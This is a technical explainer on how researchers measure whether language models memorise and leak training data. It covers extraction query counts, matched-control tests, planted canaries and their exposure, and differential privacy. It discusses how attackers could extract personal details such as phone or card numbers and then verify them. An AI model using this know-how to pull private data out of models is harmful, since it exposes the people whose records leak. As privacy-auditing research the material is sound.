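The evaluator can read all the ranks from one pass through the text, as with the generation probability. In practice, Liu and colleagues use a less strict procedure than the theorem, because many interfaces reveal probabilities only for the top few tokens, often 20. The procedure uses 1/r for tokens within that range and the ordinary probability for the rest, which is no higher than 1/r and may be much lower. When the text includes tokens outside the range, the result is an estimate, and an attacker with ideal settings could in theory need fewer queries.

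The proof also does not fully support the claim that the limit holds for any attacker, because it covers decoding settings but not prompts. Liu and colleagues prompt the model with all the text that precedes the target, and a different prompt sometimes extracts a text that this one does not.

### Whether real attackers can come close

To reach 1/8 in the example, the attacker has to use a shortlist of one token for the first digit, two for the second and four for the third, which requires knowing the number.

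We can roughly estimate how many guesses that knowledge saves. An attacker who didn't know the ranks could try every continuation whose ranks multiply to 8 or less. For three tokens there are 38 of these, so the attacker might need 38 guesses, while the ideal settings need 8 on average. For a 50-token suffix with the same product of ranks, there are about 26,000, because the few lower-ranked tokens could be anywhere, but the ideal settings would still need only 8 on average. The gap in guesses between a real attacker and the imaginary one who knows the ranks therefore grows quickly with the length of the text.

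This makes the measure more useful for ruling out danger than for demonstrating it. If b is 40 for a passage even with ideal settings, repeated sampling from the true prefix is not a practical way to extract it. If b is 3, a real attacker might need a dozen attempts or many thousands. The measure also assumes that the attacker can control decoding, which some companies don't allow.

The test can still help developers compare defences. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on passages from a collection of books and found that 20% were extractable at b = 32. After further training to follow instructions and avoid copying, the figure fell to 0.4%. Restricting what the interface revealed brought it down to 0.03%. The original 20% is not alarming by itself, since b = 32 stands for over 4 billion queries per passage.

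A low b doesn't prove memorisation either. Liu and colleagues found passages that could be extracted in few guesses among texts the model had not been trained on. They also estimated how many guesses it would take to produce ten-token passages with the help of a different language model. For many passages, b fell from about 10 with the other model to nearly 0 with Llama 3.1 8B. Some of that drop could be because Llama is better at predicting text in general.

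These figures may be far too high for an attacker who would accept any of several secrets. Liu and colleagues show that if there are M protected passages, b can fall by as much as log₂ M. Suppose each of 1,000 phone numbers takes at least a million queries on average to extract. An attacker who wanted any one of them might need as few as 1,000 queries.

### Recognising the right answer

All these counts stop at the first correct output, but an attacker may not recognise it as correct. Hayes and colleagues point out that the true text can be hard to pick out among the n outputs.

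How hard it is to pick out Colin's number depends on its generation probability. If it makes up half of all outputs, his former partner can take ten samples and pick the most common number. The evaluator's count of 5 attempts is then a fair guide to the real effort. Suppose instead that Colin's number has a probability of 0.002, and the clinic's number, which appears in many more emails, has a probability of 0.01. In 1,500 samples, Colin's number will appear about three times and the clinic's about 15. Picking the most common number then gives the wrong answer, and there may be hundreds of other numbers on the list.

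The attacker then has to check the candidates some other way. Hayes and colleagues point out that this is possible for many kinds of sensitive information, including phone numbers and credit card numbers. The effort required varies widely. A criminal may be able to test card numbers automatically, whereas Colin's former partner would have to call strangers one at a time and might alert Colin. For some secrets, the attacker has nothing to check against. If a model trained on hospital records outputs 40 different illnesses for the same patient, a stranger can't find out which is true by querying it another thousand times.

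## Separating memorised text from predictable text

A model can pass an extraction test on text that it never memorised. The "repeat after me" prompt is an extreme example. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave a chat version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia article and asked it to repeat them word for word. It succeeded for 70.1% of 3,000 articles from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 articles from after its training cutoff, so its success on the training articles is no evidence that it had memorised them.

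The same problem can arise in serious tests. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorised if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly modified version on Llama 2 13B. A 14-token prompt produced a well-known 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But a 22-token prompt produced a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. The search had put several of Brunson's words into the prompt. This method therefore can't show that Llama 2 memorised the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

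The standard prefix test does not give the model the answer in this way, but some continuations are still easy to predict, such as the rest of a list of numbers or of a licence notice. To show that a model memorised a text, an evaluator has to estimate how likely the model would have been to produce it if the text had not been in its training data.

### Training models without the text

The most direct way to find out is to train models without the text and compare them with models that had it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, call the difference counterfactual memorisation. For a text x:

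mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

The score is the share of tokens in x that the model ranks as most likely, given the true text before each one. If models trained on Colin's email predict 80% of its tokens and other models predict 50%, the email's counterfactual memorisation is 0.3.

Training a new set of models for every text would take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the same two million or so documents. About 100 of the models had seen any given document and about 300 had not, so the researchers could score every document with the same 400 models. They did this for three datasets, training 1,200 models in total. Each model had only about 112 million parameters, while OLMo 2 32B has nearly 300 times as many. The models also went through their training data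 60 times, far more often than large models usually do. Because of these differences, the scores don't carry over to commercial models.

Unusual text, such as passages in capital letters, tables and documents in several languages, had the highest scores. News reports of specific events often scored fairly high too. Two nearly identical articles about stock options scored only about 0.036, because a model that hadn't been trained on one of them had been trained on many others like it. The hardest texts also had low scores, because even the models trained on them predicted them poorly.

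A low score can therefore be misleading about privacy. If Ruth and others quoted Colin's email in a dozen replies, leaving the original out of training would make little difference to the model. The email's counterfactual memorisation would be low, even if the model readily produced his number. A developer can use the measure to learn what removing one document would achieve, but not whether the information in that document is safe.

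### Cheaper substitutes

Several researchers have tried to avoid the retraining. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, compare the tested model with a single reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language. They measure memorisation in bits:

bits memorised = log₂ (probability of the text under the tested model / its probability under the reference model)

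If the ratio is below 1, the result is zero. Suppose the reference model has no information about Colin's number and gives it a probability of one in ten million, while the tested model gives it 0.48. The ratio is 4.8 million, so the tested model has memorised about 22 bits.

The measured amount of memorisation depends on the reference model. In experiments with real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a much larger dataset that included the tested model's training data. The reference models may therefore have memorised some of the same text, which would make the tested model's memorisation look smaller than it is.

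*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) separates memorised from predictable text using only the tested model. It compares the probability of a suffix after its true prefix with the suffix's average probability after many other prefixes drawn at random from the training data. The suffix counts as memorised if it is likely after the true prefix and much less likely after the others. In the paper's example, a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The name is a common placeholder that could follow many prefixes, so this completion is weak evidence of memorisation.

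In the largest Llama and OPT models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria would label as memorised failed this test. About 40% failed even in a collection of sequences that each appear only once in the training data. To validate the method, they compared it with counterfactual memorisation on 50 examples from Wikipedia, using a small GPT-2 model that they retrained without each example in turn. The correlation of 0.71 is encouraging, but the test was very small.

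The method can filter out phrases that are likely almost anywhere, but not text that is predictable from its own prefix. For example, the numbers from 51 to 75 are very unlikely to follow a random prefix but almost certain to follow the numbers from 26 to 50. The method would count them as memorised, although any good model could continue the list.

Tiwari and colleagues describe three other approaches. One, from 2024, estimates memorisation from checkpoints saved during training. Another, from 2025, relates a model's output probabilities to how often phrases occur in its training data, which is difficult to compute for a very large dataset. A third, also from 2025, sets a stricter standard than counterfactual memorisation but still requires retraining the model for every text.

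### Comparing training text with similar unseen text

Cooper and colleagues keep the model fixed and compare texts. The evaluator collects controls, which are texts that were not in the training data. They should match the tested texts as closely as possible in source, format, length and anything else that could affect how predictable they are. The evaluator then runs the same test on both groups and scores each text, for example by its generation probability. Since the model can't have memorised the controls, their scores show how high a text can score through predictability alone.

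To decide whether a text's score is high enough, Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, a statistical method based on ranks. With N controls, the conformal p-value of a text s is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

The evaluator chooses an acceptable false-positive rate in advance, and calls the text memorised if p is no higher than that rate.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model has memorised certain emails from a company. They collect 99 emails that the same offices wrote after the model's training data ended, and compute the generation probability of a 50-token suffix from each. The five highest values are 0.02, 0.008, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.0004. The evaluator accepts a false-positive rate of 5% and tests three older emails:

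| Email | Generation probability | Controls scoring at least as high | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0 | 0.01 | Memorised |
| B | 0.005 | 2 | 0.03 | Memorised |
| C | 0.0004 | 5 | 0.06 | No conclusion |

The same rule can be written as a threshold. A text passes if it scores above the Kth-highest control score, where K is the false-positive rate times N + 1, rounded down. Here K is 5, so an email must score above 0.0004, and email C fails because it scores exactly 0.0004. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an email would have to score above the highest control, so only email A would pass. The evaluator can't set the false-positive rate below 1%, because with 99 controls p is never less than 1/100.

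If a tested email was not in the training data and the evaluator chose it in the same way as the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It must land in the top five to pass, so its chance of passing is 5%. This guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the scores, and ties can only make false positives rarer.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of controls the evaluator might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true false-positive rate would be between about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of such sets. The guarantee also applies to each text separately, so an evaluator who tested 1,000 unseen emails at a rate of 5% should expect about 50 false positives. Keeping the chance of even one false positive below 0.1% across 5,000 texts would require about five million controls.

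The test limits how often an evaluator wrongly calls a text memorised, but not how often they miss one that is.

This approach also handles "repeat after me" prompts without a special rule to exclude them. The model repeats the controls as well as it repeats the training text, so the threshold rises and nothing passes it.

### When the controls are wrong

A recent text can contain old material. If one of the 99 control emails quotes a message from the training data, the model may have memorised that part, and the control's high score will raise the threshold. If this is true of the email that scored 0.02, replacing it with an ordinary one would lower the threshold at the 1% level to 0.008. Such contamination makes the evaluator miss memorised text, but it doesn't produce false positives.

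Badly matched controls are more dangerous than contaminated ones. If the evaluator tests company newsletters and uses personal emails as controls, the newsletters may score higher just because they contain more stock phrases. The threshold is then too low, and the real false-positive rate can be much higher than the stated one. An evaluator can look for contamination by searching for the source of high-scoring controls, but no similar check proves that two groups of texts are equally predictable.

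Sometimes there is no good match. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, since Arthur Conan Doyle will not write any more. An evaluator could compare the stories with recent mysteries by other writers, but would have to make clear that this is a looser comparison.

### Results on Wikipedia

The prefix test of OLMo 2 32B described earlier used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data. Cooper and colleagues added 5,000 control passages from articles dated 2024, after the training data ended. The false-positive floor in the table is the rate at which the same test would flag text that the model was not trained on.

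| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10-token suffixes, the floor is about 24% of the rate for training passages. An evaluator who tested only training passages would have attributed the entire 7.54% to memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the floor is close to zero, and it comes from a single control that contained older text. This is good support for the usual 50-token threshold, at least for encyclopedia articles.

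The same researchers then used generation probabilities, sampling from a shortlist of 40 tokens. To keep false positives to about 0.1%, they could count a 10-token suffix as evidence of memorisation only if its probability was above 0.95, because the model could predict some of the controls almost perfectly. For a 50-token suffix, the threshold was only about 0.000009. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they found evidence of memorisation for 1.06% of passages with the short suffixes and 2.64% with the long ones, although the model reproduced far fewer of the long suffixes.

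Contaminated controls had a large effect at the strictest setting, where a passage has to beat every control. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. Removing them raised the share of passages with evidence of memorisation from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Matched controls also help to check whether larger models memorise more or just predict text better. Cooper and colleagues used the same controls to set a separate threshold for each size of OLMo 2, and sampled without a shortlist. At a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, the extraction rates were 2.74% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 3.68% for the 13-billion model and 3.70% for the 32-billion model. The difference between the two larger models was too small to be meaningful at this setting, but became clear when the researchers allowed more false positives.

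None of these thresholds applies directly to Colin's phone number. Its digits are much harder to guess than the next few words of an encyclopedia article, so it needs its own controls.

### Results on books

Cooper and colleagues instead studied how much of one particular document a model has memorised, using Llama 3.1 70B and four books from its training data. As a control, they paired each book with a newer one by the same author, published after the training data ended. They paired *The Da Vinci Code* with Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*.

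They split each book into overlapping windows, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and computed the probability of the model generating each suffix from its prefix. They used the highest probability in the newer book as the threshold for the older one, after removing passages that quoted earlier sources. For example, the control for *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in Llama's training data.

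The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. The share of each book covered by suffixes above its threshold was:

- 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*
- 53.3% for *The Hunger Games*
- 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates
- almost nothing for *Killer Instinct*, by Joseph Finder, where only one suffix passed

These results have no guaranteed false-positive rate. The windows overlap, and each threshold depends on the most predictable passage in a single control book. Some passages in the older book could be more predictable than that without being memorised. But two findings suggest this is not the main explanation. The method found almost nothing in *Killer Instinct*, so it does not flag every older book. And 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed when the researchers made the threshold 100,000 times higher.

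Most of this memorised text would never appear in practice. A user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of generating a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand queries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 queries per passage, a user could generate 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, or at least 18.7% if each suffix may contain up to five edits.

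### A stricter definition of extractable memorisation

These results led Cooper and colleagues to propose a new definition. A text is extractably memorised only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. Its score is above a threshold set by a matched comparison.
2. A fixed procedure produces it within a realistic number of queries, with a high probability such as 95%.

The "repeat after me" prompt fails the comparison, although it meets the query condition. Much of *The Da Vinci Code* passes, but extracting it would take far too many queries.

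The number of queries depends on the decoding method as well as the model. Beam search recovered some passages of *The Da Vinci Code* using about as much compute as 20 samples. Some of these passages, covering 1.8% of the book, would not have appeared verbatim in 100,000 ordinary samples. The definition allows for this by including any decoding procedure that uses a similar amount of compute. But an outsider needs enough access to the model's token probabilities to run beam search.

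The definition assumes a realistic number of queries, but not necessarily a realistic attacker. The evaluator can choose the prompts, which in these experiments were true prefixes. The definition also doesn't require anyone to recognise the output as training text. Colin's number could therefore count as extractably memorised even if his former partner had no way of getting it.

### Completing text that was not in the training data

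Some researchers argue that extraction is weaker evidence of memorisation than it appears, because models can complete long passages that were never in their training data. Much of the evidence for this comes from *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025).

They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. For each model, they collected all the documents whose first 25 tokens made it produce the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for about 150,000 documents. They then deleted these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

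The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences. When Liu and colleagues used a much stricter filter, which deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the models still completed about 1%. That filter removed almost a third of the training data.

Many of the sequences that the model still completed after the exact deletion were templates, such as a genealogy website's text with a different surname on each page. Liu and colleagues chose a few of these remaining sequences at random and found near-copies of each in the training data. After the strictest filter, most of the sequences that the model still completed were patterns that a model can simply continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the exact-deletion experiment with a model from the OLMo 2 family, also notes that many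 of the sequences the original model completed were licences and other boilerplate.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained existing models further on altered copies of a new text. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, and chose different tokens each time. No copy contained a long stretch of the original, yet even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original exactly.

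Morris and colleagues point out that a model can answer an addition problem it has never seen, so producing a training text does not prove that the model memorised it. They trained small models on deduplicated datasets of different sizes and prompted them with the first 32 tokens of 64-token sequences. With very little training data, the models always reproduced the other 32 tokens. As the dataset grew, the success rate fell almost to the rate for 10,000 sequences the models had not seen. Morris and colleagues concluded that, with enough deduplicated data, generalisation explains all successful extraction.

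Cooper and colleagues reply that neither team removed near-copies of training data from the texts it treated as unseen. A model trained on a thousand almost identical pages has effectively been trained on the next one too, so completing that page is a sign of memorisation. They add that a negative result from one test does not invalidate a properly calibrated result from another.

The reply is convincing for the deletion experiment, and Liu and colleagues largely agree with it. Their own search found the near-copies, and they mainly criticise the common practice of deciding whether a text was in the training data by looking for exact overlaps. The experiment with altered copies supports the same point, since the copies together contained the whole text.

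The reply is less decisive against Morris and colleagues. They took an extra step to remove duplicates but do not report removing near-copies. If near-copies remained, the models may have reproduced some of the "unseen" sequences from memory, which would bring the two rates closer together. But their experiment is a kind of matched comparison, and by Cooper and colleagues' own standard, equal rates give no evidence of memorisation. The result is therefore a fair warning about small models and deduplicated text. It is much weaker evidence about real training data, in which some text appears hundreds of times, or about individual passages that an average could hide.

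Part of the objection still holds. If near-copies count as training data, evaluators have to decide how similar a text must be to qualify. The rule must be loose enough to include a page with one changed word, but not so loose that ordinary generalisation becomes memorisation by definition. Cooper and colleagues ask evaluators to state how much difference they allow, but this does not settle how much they should allow.

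The experiments also show that a model can complete a text even if a particular document containing it was not in the training data. This matters when someone asks a company to delete their information. Even if the company removes Colin's email and trains a new model from scratch, the model may still produce his number if the training data includes Ruth's replies quoting the email.

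## Tests with planted secrets

An evaluator can avoid most problems with controls and near-copies by making up a secret and adding it to the training data. Researchers call such a secret a canary.

With real text, the evaluator doesn't know exactly how often a secret appears or how easy it is to guess. Colin's number may appear in one email or in a dozen replies, and someone who knows that local numbers begin with 555 has only 10,000 left to try. With a canary, the evaluator chooses the number of copies and draws the secret at random from a known set. For a random nine-digit number, the prior guess probability, or the chance of guessing it without the model, is exactly one in a billion. The other numbers in the set are ideal controls because only chance determined which one was planted.

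### Measuring exposure

The usual way to score a canary comes from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small model on the result. They then computed the probability that the model gave to this sentence and to the same sentence with every other nine-digit number. A canary's rank is its place in this list, with the most probable number first. Its exposure is

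exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

There are 10⁹ possible numbers, so the first term is 29.9:

| Rank of the secret | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |

A number the model never saw typically ranks near the middle of the list, with an exposure of about 1. The planted number ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the second-ranked number, which differed from it by one digit.

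Ranking every candidate is impractical for longer secrets, such as 16-digit credit card numbers, so Carlini and colleagues offer two shortcuts. The evaluator can score a random sample of candidates and measure the share that score at least as well as the canary. If one in 1,000 does, the exposure is about 10. If none does, the evaluator can fit a curve to the sample's scores and extrapolate. The extrapolated exposure can exceed the true maximum, which helps distinguish a canary that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead.

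Even when a canary has the highest possible exposure, a greedy extraction test can fail to recover it. After "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, although the planted number started with 2. The researchers recovered such canaries with a search that always extends the most probable unfinished number, which took about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. In a series of tests with about a billion possible secrets, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

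Exposure therefore describes the risk from an attacker who knows the format of the secret and can see the model's probabilities. This attacker may not need to check the answer, because a fully exposed secret ranks first among the possible secrets. But that works only if the training data contains just one secret in that format. If thousands of people wrote "My new number is" in the training data, the top-ranked number may not be Colin's.

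Exposure values also can't be compared across formats. Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, looked for ten real social security and credit card numbers, and extracted three. They extracted a social security number with an exposure of 32 but failed to extract a credit card number with an exposure of 36. The maximum exposure is about 30 for nine digits and 53 for 16, so the credit card number was still far from the top of the ranking of possible numbers.

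Google used the same method on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails. The researchers planted random phrases among about a billion training sequences. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times had an exposure of only about 10, which puts it in the top thousandth of possible phrases.

### How many copies it takes

Exposure shows that a model has encoded a secret, but many developers want to know when the model will output it. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) studied how this depends on the number of copies of the secret in the data used for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

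The canaries were 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each with the text that came before it in a record. Each appeared in the training data a fixed number of times:

| Copies | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different secrets | 200 | 150 | 150 | 120 | 100 | 80 |

The researchers kept another 1,000 records of the same kind out of training as references. They mixed the canaries with 75,000 other examples and fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. One of them, VaultGemma, had been pretrained with differential privacy.

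They trained each model in three ways. The first used no protection. The second used clipping, which limits how strongly any one example can change the model in a training step. The third used differential privacy with an epsilon of 5, which combines clipping with random noise. They repeated every run three times with different random seeds.

They gave the model the text before each secret and made one greedy attempt. An attempt counted as an extraction if the right address or number appeared anywhere in the output. The table shows the lowest number of copies at which at least half of the secrets were extracted.

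| Model | No protection | Clipping only | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Without protection, the rate for LLaMA rose from 16% at five copies to 64% at ten and 100% at 50. VaultGemma fell just short of the threshold, with 46% at 50 copies. No model leaked more than 1% of the secrets that appeared once, so lucky guesses can't explain much of the leakage at higher counts.

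Clipping helped some models at moderate repetition. At ten copies, it cut the extraction rate for LLaMA to 2% and for Gemma 2 from 88% to 41%. But at 50 copies, both models leaked every secret, and Gemma 3 leaked more with clipping (83%) than without (62%). With differential privacy, no model leaked any secret at any number of copies tested.

### Scores that did not pick out the leaks

Noor and colleagues also checked whether statistical scores could identify which planted secrets would leak. They tested loss, exposure and a membership inference score. Loss is lower for text to which the model assigns higher probability. They judged each score by the probability that it ranked a leaked secret above one that didn't leak, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across the unprotected and clipped models, loss and exposure both reached 0.69 and the membership score reached 0.54.

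These results are poor, because the extraction rates for unprotected LLaMA imply that ranking its secrets by number of copies alone would have scored about 0.96, compared with about 0.70 for loss and exposure.

*The Secret Sharer* measures exposure by comparing the true secret with other values in the same sentence. Noor and colleagues instead compared each canary with reference records, which contain different text, so their study doesn't test exposure as originally defined. Their membership score orders the canaries in almost the same way as loss does, which would explain why the two scores performed almost identically. Both scores can be misleading when a record is easy to predict. The study is still good evidence against using loss or this membership score to find the secrets that will leak.

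### What the training task contributed

The test assumes that the attacker knows the text before the secret, so it is a form of prefix test. Training also prepared the models for this test. In 35,000 of the ordinary examples, the task was to list the personal details in a passage. The canaries, which made up about a tenth of the training data, trained the models to fill in a private field that was missing from the prompt.

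That last feature can make a large difference. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study done at OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to turn rough emails into formal ones, and planted a four-digit code in some of the formal versions. In some experiments the rough version also contained the code, and in others the researchers blacked it out. When the code was visible during training, the models learned to copy it and could not recall it once it was removed from the prompt, even after extensive repetition. When the code was hidden during training, the models could learn to recall it reliably.

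The canaries in Noor and colleagues' study are the hidden kind. Suppose a company instead trains a model to tidy up emails, and Colin's number appears in both the original and the tidied version. If the model learns to predict only the tidied version, it can get the number right by copying it from the original. The study's rates would then probably overstate the risk to Colin for the same number of copies in the training data.

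### Whether repetition caused the leakage

The secrets with 50 copies were different from those with a single copy, so the groups could have differed in how easy they were to memorise. Noor and colleagues therefore trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 secrets at several levels of repetition. The extraction rate rose from zero at one copy to 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at 50. Repetition itself had a strong effect, at least for this model.

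The rates at low repetition are less certain to hold in another dataset. The main experiment trained each model on all six groups together, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that canaries can affect one another. In their tests with Qwen3 1.7B, canaries with two copies had clearly raised exposure when others in the same run had up to 64. When every canary had two copies, exposure fell to the level expected without memorisation. The runs also differed in the total number of canary examples, so the cause is uncertain. But an evaluator who mixes repetition levels may conclude that two copies are dangerous when they would be harmless in a dataset without heavily repeated secrets.

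The differences between models are even less reliable. Noor and colleagues ran a second set of experiments in which they chose training settings for each model separately to improve its performance on the ordinary tasks. VaultGemma without protection leaked 96% of the secrets that had ten copies, compared with none in the main experiment. Gemma 3 went from 1% to 94%. Each threshold in the table therefore applies only to a particular combination of model and training settings. A developer can't conclude from the table that VaultGemma is safe to fine-tune on data in which each customer appears ten times.

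### What zero extractions can rule out

The result for differential privacy is impressive, but zero extractions among 80 secrets doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance that none of 80 secrets comes out is

(1 − r)⁸⁰

This is 5% when r is 3.7%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate for secrets with 50 copies is 3.7%. If a company had 10,000 customers whose details each appeared 50 times, up to 370 customers' details could be extracted at that rate.

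Across all models, runs and repetition levels, the count was zero out of 9,600. This larger number adds less evidence than it seems to, because every run used the same 800 secrets and 620 of them had ten copies or fewer. In the main experiment, VaultGemma leaked none of those 620 even without differential privacy, so there was no leakage to prevent among them.

The 3.7% limit also applies only to one greedy attempt prompted with the true preceding text. The researchers also drew ten random samples per secret and again found nothing. But if the model would generate a secret in 1% of samples, ten samples would miss it about 90% of the time.

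Another possible explanation is that the protected models leaked less because they had learned less. In the main experiment, differential privacy badly hurt performance on the ordinary tasks. LLaMA's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another was 47%, compared with 81% with clipping only. The second set of experiments makes this explanation less likely, because Gemma 2 reached 79% on the same task with differential privacy, compared with 87% without protection, and still leaked none of the secrets tested. The noise seems to have prevented the leaks while preserving most of the useful learning.

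### Choosing the canary

Carlini and colleagues reported that the exact format of a canary made little difference to their results, although the choice of random values did. Later work has found much larger effects.

In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have underestimated leakage by planting the wrong secrets, or canaries. The developers of models such as PaLM 2 and Gemini planted sequences of random tokens and found little memorisation, while researchers who attacked finished models extracted a lot of text. The attackers found whatever was easiest to extract, and random tokens may not be easy to memorise.

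To test this, they made canaries by adding a one-token secret to ordinary passages. They chose the token at random, picked one that was rare in the training data or rarely followed the preceding text, or invented a new one. They then used membership inference to tell planted canaries from similar unplanted ones. The table shows the share of planted canaries they identified while wrongly flagging 1% of the unplanted ones.

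| Model | Random token | Unlikely combination | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.2% | 19.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.8% | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 52.4% | 28.2% |

An evaluator who planted only random tokens in the Qwen model would have missed most of the leakage. But no design was best for every model. For Llama, the new tokens did worse than the random ones. Training settings also mattered, since raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, nearly doubled the rate for Llama's new tokens to 54.6%.

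These figures measure the detection of canaries, and the best canary for detection may not be the best for extraction. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) compares detection with extraction on Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned on the Enron emails. The canaries included random tokens, real emails, a template filled with invented personal details, and emails written by a language model at different temperatures, with higher temperatures producing stranger emails.

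Very strange emails worked best for membership inference, but more natural emails, generated at low to moderate temperatures, worked best for extraction. To measure extraction, the evaluator gave the model 50 tokens and asked for the next ten, then subtracted the number of successes on canaries that had not been planted.

Purely random text was often hard to memorise. The researchers used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters. In tests on a smaller model, the more parameters they trained, the stranger the most detectable canaries were. When they trained the entire model, they could detect even random tokens almost perfectly. Noor and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

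### When a worst-case canary is appropriate

A worst-case canary is one that the evaluator designs to leak as easily as possible. It is the right choice for testing a guarantee that covers every possible record, such as differential privacy, because a single record that leaks more than epsilon allows violates the guarantee. It also helps developers compare training methods, since they can't tell which method is safer if the canary never leaks.

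It is misleading to treat the leakage rate from a test with planted secrets, or canaries, as the share of real people's details at risk. Colin's email will never contain a token invented for a test. To estimate the risk to emails like his, an evaluator should plant invented phone numbers in similar emails, with a realistic number of copies and in the same kind of training task. Mitchell and colleagues note that canaries that resemble the private data may also reassure users more about data like theirs.

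Even realistic canaries lack some features of real records. For example, Colin's number may also appear in a contact list or a forwarded message, in wording the evaluator didn't think to imitate. Planting canaries also requires control over training. For models that already exist, *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses random strings already present in web data, such as shortened links. These strings resemble passwords more than phone numbers or medical histories.

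A canary designed to represent the worst case may also fail to do so. New tokens leaked less than random ones in Llama, and canaries that are easy to detect can be hard to extract. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a canary with few copies very late in training could show more memorisation than one with many copies earlier. They recommend repeating the test with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another value, and varying the timing and the accompanying canaries, before applying the result to real records.

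## Whether membership inference and differential privacy can stand in for extraction tests

Training a model with differential privacy limits extraction, but the limit is only useful for secrets that are hard to guess. A good result on a membership inference test gives much less assurance. Many developers use one of these methods instead of testing whether a model reproduces particular texts, because they assume that a model that does well by either standard will also resist extraction. This saves a lot of work, since they don't need prefixes, planted secrets or repeated sampling.

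### Where the assumption comes from

Extraction attacks used membership inference from early on. The researchers who attacked GPT-2 in 2021 had it generate large amounts of text, then used membership inference to find the passages that probably came from its training data (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, 2025). *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) notes that researchers often use success at membership inference as a proxy for memorisation. The idea is still common in industry. A blog post by the software company JetBrains, *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks*, distinguishes the two attacks but says memorisation creates "ripe conditions for both".

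The assumption also comes from theory. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022) treats privacy attacks as games that an attacker wins or loses. It shows that a defence that stops attackers from telling apart two models whose training data differs in one record also limits their success at membership inference and at reconstructing a record. Extraction looks very similar to reconstruction, so it seemed natural to assume that the same defence would limit extraction too.

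Differential privacy is especially attractive because it holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. It is established enough that NIST, the US standards agency, has published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

### What differential privacy guarantees

Let M be a training algorithm that involves some randomness, and let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes E,

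Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

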